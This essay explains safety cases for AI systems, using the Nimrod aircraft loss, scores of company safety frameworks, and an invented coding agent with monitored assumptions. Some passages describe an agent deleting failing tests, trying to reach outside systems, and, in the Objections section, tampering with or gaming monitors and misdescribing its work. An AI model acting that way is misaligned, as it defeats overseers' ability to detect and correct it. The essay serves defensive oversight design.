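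### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can exist on paper without protecting anyone. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

The Nimrod had been covered by a safety case for about 18 months when it was lost. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the safety case, with the firm QinetiQ as independent adviser (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. Yet *The Nimrod Review* called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have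 prevented the loss.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a belief causes harm before anyone writes down a claim, because it affects how hard people look for dangers.

The belief also had a weak basis. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the accident depended on three design flaws, which dated from 1969, 1979 and 1989, so for about half of those 30 years the Nimrod did not yet have the combination of flaws that destroyed it. Earlier incidents should also have been a warning.

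### What AI companies write down

Most AI companies say little about what their safety measures assume. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

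The table gives the results for six criteria that concern assumptions, monitoring and responsibility.

| What the policy should contain | Best score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions behind measures against loss of control | 50% | 10 of 12 |
| Measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse | 10% | 12 of 12 |
| A process for finding unknown risks before release | 10% | 12 of 12 |
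| A process for finding new kinds of risk after release | 50% | 9 of 12 |
| Checks that safeguards still work | 43% | 6 of 12 |
| Named owners of risks | 75% | 7 of 12 |

Google DeepMind scored 50% for assumptions. It acknowledged that its measures depend on assumptions, such as those about what a model is inclined to do, but it did not list them for particular measures. Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly against those of competitors, so a competitor with weak safeguards could lower even a written standard.

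These scores measure what companies publish, which may be more or less than what they do. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The scores also predate the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped third-ranked G42 write its policy.

OpenAI has since become more specific about the documentation it wants before each frontier training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each level of ability brings new complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. In November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass one review before staff may use it and another before release.

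Several of OpenAI's September guidelines deal with failed assumptions. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says that someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause all affected training if a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the safety case.

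The guidelines also partly answer a criticism by Feakins and colleagues that most AI safety cases argue a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A safety case that starts during training can at least influence how developers build the model.

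### Safety cases or risk reports

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases are useful. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they damage people's thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

This is an argument for writing risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report estimates how large the risk is and sets out the evidence in both directions. Whoever writes a safety case knows from the start which conclusion they have to reach, and this can produce a flawed case, as it did for the Nimrod aircraft. A company can also write an honest risk report about a system that is not very safe, but it could not honestly make a safety case for that system.

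Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks from the start of development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to bad safety cases. Safety cases also have the advantage of making a claim that someone can show to be false. A risk report might conclude that the risk is "low but not negligible", which commits nobody to anything if circumstances change.

For the most capable AI models, a risk report is probably a more honest format than a safety case for now, since even OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration. But the report needs to state the conditions under which its estimate stops applying, and what the company will do then. The entries in the example below would fit either format.

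### A coding agent with three assumptions

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They found that a company like this would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which it could include in its own safety case, but that frontier developers do not make these available.

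Here is a simpler example with invented figures. A software company has a coding agent do 200 tasks a day in a sealed environment. In its safety case, the company claims that for the next 90 days the agent will not harm any outside computer system. The company argues that the agent rarely tries to reach such systems, since it never did so in 300 tests, and that the environment will stop it if it tries.

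| Assumption | The claim holds while | Latest value | Distance to failure | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment is isolated | At least one of two barriers blocks every route out | Both barriers work | One barrier to spare | Hourly connection tests of each barrier | Head of infrastructure |
| The agent behaves in use as it did in tests | It breaks minor rules at most twice as often in use | 1.2 times as often | The ratio can grow by a factor of 1.7 | Logs of tests and real tasks, scored in the same way | Head of testing |
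| The mix of tasks is stable | At most 1% of tasks are of untested kinds | 0.4% | The share can grow by a factor of 2.5 | Automatic sorting of tasks, with a sample for staff to check | Head of safety |

A single open route breaks isolation, so there is no margin that shrinks gradually, and the company counts barriers instead. The two barriers are a firewall around the agent's environment and a separate filter on everything that leaves the company's network. If the company tested only whether the agent could get out, the loss of one barrier would go unnoticed, like the latent failures in the aviation rules. It therefore has to test each barrier separately. It also has to check that no single mistake can open both, as an error in a shared configuration file could.

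The figure for behaviour works much like a gain margin. Attempts to attack outsiders are too rare to compare between testing and real use, so the company compares a more common kind of misbehaviour, such as deleting a software test that keeps failing. The agent does this in 2.0% of test tasks and 2.4% of real ones. This comparison is useful only if serious misbehaviour increases in step with minor misbehaviour. The company has little evidence for this and should list it as a further assumption.

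Feakins and colleagues describe a practice in which the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In this example, the owner needs the authority to stop the agent and should have no strong reason to keep it running, so a sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of tasks would be a poor choice to own the task mix.

The 90 days also end early if the company installs a new version of the model, because the 300 tests covered only the old one. One of the timing problems Barrett and colleagues list for RobotCorp's case is that capabilities can grow during the period a claim covers.

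### Noticing that an assumption has failed

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false or has lost its support. The number of tasks an agent finishes each day is not a safety performance indicator, because it doesn't test a safety claim.

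For the coding agent, one indicator comes from a small program that tries every hour to get past each barrier and contact an outside server. If it gets past either one, the company has one fewer working barrier than its safety case states. The other two indicators are the ratio of rule-breaking in use to rule-breaking in tests, and the share of tasks of a kind that the tests didn't cover.

Chance alone will sometimes push the share of unfamiliar tasks above a 1% daily limit. At a rate of 0.4%, the agent gets fewer than one unfamiliar task a day on average, but about once every three weeks it will get three or more, which is above the limit. Staff who keep getting false alarms may start to ignore the alarm. Counting over 30 days instead of one removes nearly all the false alarms but delays the real ones. If the share of unfamiliar tasks jumped to 5%, the alarm would come after about 4 days,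 and if it rose only to 2%, after about 12.

In a dynamic safety case, software connects the indicators to the written argument. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the software marks every claim that depends on it as unsupported and alerts the owner. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015 as a remedy for safety cases that nobody updates once a system is in use.

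The connection also helps keep the numbers consistent. Zou warns that a system's simulations, monitors and safety case may each use different definitions of acceptable risk or different operating limits. Suppose the monitoring team finds the alarm annoying and raises its threshold to 3%, as staff at Bhopal raised theirs, while the safety case still relies on 1%. If the monitor and the safety case take the threshold from the same place, the change will appear in the safety case, and somebody will have to justify it.

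How long a failure lasts matters as much as how often one happens. Suppose the isolation fails twice a year, and each failure lasts until somebody finds and repairs it. If that takes 30 days, the agent runs outside its safety case for 60 days a year, or about 16% of the time. If it takes half a day, the agent does so for one day a year, or about 0.3% of the time. A 30-day delay can happen without neglect, because inspections every two months take 30 days on average to find a fault. Daily inspections take half a day on average. The 16% and 0.3% figures estimate P(not A) in the total-probability formula.

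OpenAI is aiming for much shorter delays. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, from August 2026, reports that OpenAI's target is an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. With two failures a year and immediate repairs, a system would be uncovered for one hour a year, or about 0.01% of the time. But the 30 minutes start only once the monitoring has detected a concern.

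Failures that monitors miss can easily account for most of the time an agent spends outside its safety case. Suppose monitors find nine failures in ten after half a day but miss the tenth for 180 days, about as long as the open connection in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed. The average delay is then about 18 days, and with two failures a year the agent is outside its safety case about 10% of the time. Finding the nine instantly would hardly change this figure, but an additional inspection that found the tenth after 30 days would reduce it to about 2%. Adding a slow, broad check of a different kind is therefore more useful than speeding up the existing monitors.

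### Limiting the harm

The company also needs to know how much could go wrong before anyone notices. The agent made no attempt to reach outside systems in 300 tests. If it really made one in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tests would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a limit of one in a million would take about 3 million tests with no attempts.

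By the same method, the Nimrod's record was weak evidence. Even 30 years without any fire would have supported only an upper limit of about 10% a year on the chance of a fatal fire somewhere in the fleet. The safety case was completed 16 years after the last of the three design flaws was introduced, and 16 years without any fire would have supported a limit of about 17% a year.

The calculation assumes that the tests are both independent and representative. If the 300 tests are really 30 exercises that the agent repeated ten times in nearly the same way, they provide little more evidence than 30 tests would, and the limit rises to about 10%.

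The limit also depends on the agent's behaviour and the task mix, but when these change it weakens by a calculable amount, as the coverage of a conformal prediction does. If the agent tries to reach outside systems twice as often in use as in tests, the limit rises from 1% to 2%. If 1% of tasks are also of untested kinds, and the company assumes the worst about all of them, the limit rises further, to about 3%. The company has to plan for both changes at once, since new kinds of task might also bring out worse behaviour.

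At 200 tasks a day, a limit of 3% means the company can't rule out six attempts a day, though the true number may well be zero. The safety case therefore depends mostly on isolation. The next table shows what a failure of isolation could expose, depending on how long it lasts.

| Failure lasts | Share of the year uncovered, with two failures | Tasks during one failure | Attempts that the tests cannot rule out |
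|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 6,000 | 180 |
| Half a day | 0.3% | 100 | 3 |
| Half an hour | 0.01% | About 4 | About 0.1 |

The company can reduce these numbers further by running fewer tasks at once and giving the agent no passwords that work on outside systems. It can also hold the agent's code for a day before releasing it, because stopping the agent does nothing about code already in shipped products. Barrett and colleagues list this as another timing problem for RobotCorp. If the company finds a failure within half a day, all the affected code is still on hold, but if it takes 30 days, about 29 days' worth has already gone out.

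The company should decide on its response before anything fails, when nobody is under pressure to keep the agent running. The response can vary with the failure:

- If one barrier fails, the agent may finish its current tasks but start no new ones until staff have repaired it.
- If both fail, a program stops every task at once, cancels the agent's passwords and blocks the release of its code.
- If too many tasks are unfamiliar, those tasks go to people, and the agent continues with the rest.
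- If the agent breaks minor rules more than twice as often as in tests, the company stops it and repeats the tests.

The plan should also state what evidence the company needs before it restarts the agent, and someone other than the person who wants to restart it should judge that evidence. The stop command must not travel through the environment that has just failed, just as a car with weak brakes needs a fallback other than braking. Practising the plan also helps, and Stelling and colleagues credit NVIDIA's policy with committing to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans.

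### Objections

The table of three assumptions is incomplete because the safety case also relies on reviewers to catch harmful flaws hidden in the agent's code. The company's own staff carry that code out of the sealed environment whenever they release it. If a hidden flaw in the code then harms a customer, the claim is false even though the isolation worked perfectly.

A dissent report might catch this omission, because its author has a reason to look for one. But nobody can show that a list of assumptions is complete, and reporting and monitoring are little help with an assumption that nobody has thought of. Limits on exposure are more useful here, because a one-day hold on new code and a cap on the number of tasks reduce the harm from many kinds of failure, including some that nobody listed. This is a good reason to spend more on these limits than the listed risks alone would justify.

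All this can also become paperwork that replaces thought. Barrett and colleagues see two new pressures in that direction. Companies want faster decisions, and they increasingly use AI to write the documents, which may look coherent even though nobody involved understands the system. They propose that the decision-maker write a short statement of what they do and don't understand, then show that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. One could ask the head of infrastructure, for example, to predict which alarms would sound if the firewall failed.

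Barrett and colleagues have designed such tests but have not yet given them to anyone. The statement could also easily become one more form to fill in. Still, asking a few unexpected questions would probably have revealed more about the Nimrod safety case than its format did.

Honest criticism also requires people who feel free to make it. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the way OpenAI handled this has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are one side in a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right that colleagues are afraid, OpenAI's dissent reports will be less useful than its guidelines suggest, because the people who write them work for the company they have to criticise.

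A capable model might also influence the monitors. Barrett and colleagues count attacks on the assurance infrastructure itself as one way harm could occur. The coding agent's three indicators differ considerably in how vulnerable they are to this influence. The hourly connection test doesn't involve the agent, so the agent can affect it only by tampering with the test program or its results. The sorting of tasks is more vulnerable if it relies on the agent's own descriptions of its work. The comparison of behaviour in tests and in use is the most vulnerable, because an agent that knows what counts as minor rule-breaking could avoid it and still misbehave seriously.

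Developers can make such influence harder. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines require records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards. Help Net Security describes OpenAI monitors that inspect a model's internal activity at every step, in addition to its actions and any available reasoning. These monitors don't have to rely on the model's own account of what it is doing, whereas Anthropic's transcript monitor in effect did. But they can still miss patterns that their designers did not anticipate. Developers should therefore give most weight to indicators that the agent cannot influence, and treat good results from the others as weak evidence.

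Finally, the estimate of two isolation failures a year might come from a single year in which the company found two. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one failure every four years to seven a year, and the count leaves out any failures that nobody found. With a delay of 30 days, the agent would be outside its safety case for somewhere between 2% and 59% of the time, a range too wide to be much use. With a delay of half a day, the range is 0.03% to 1%, so the company has much less need to know how often its isolation fails.
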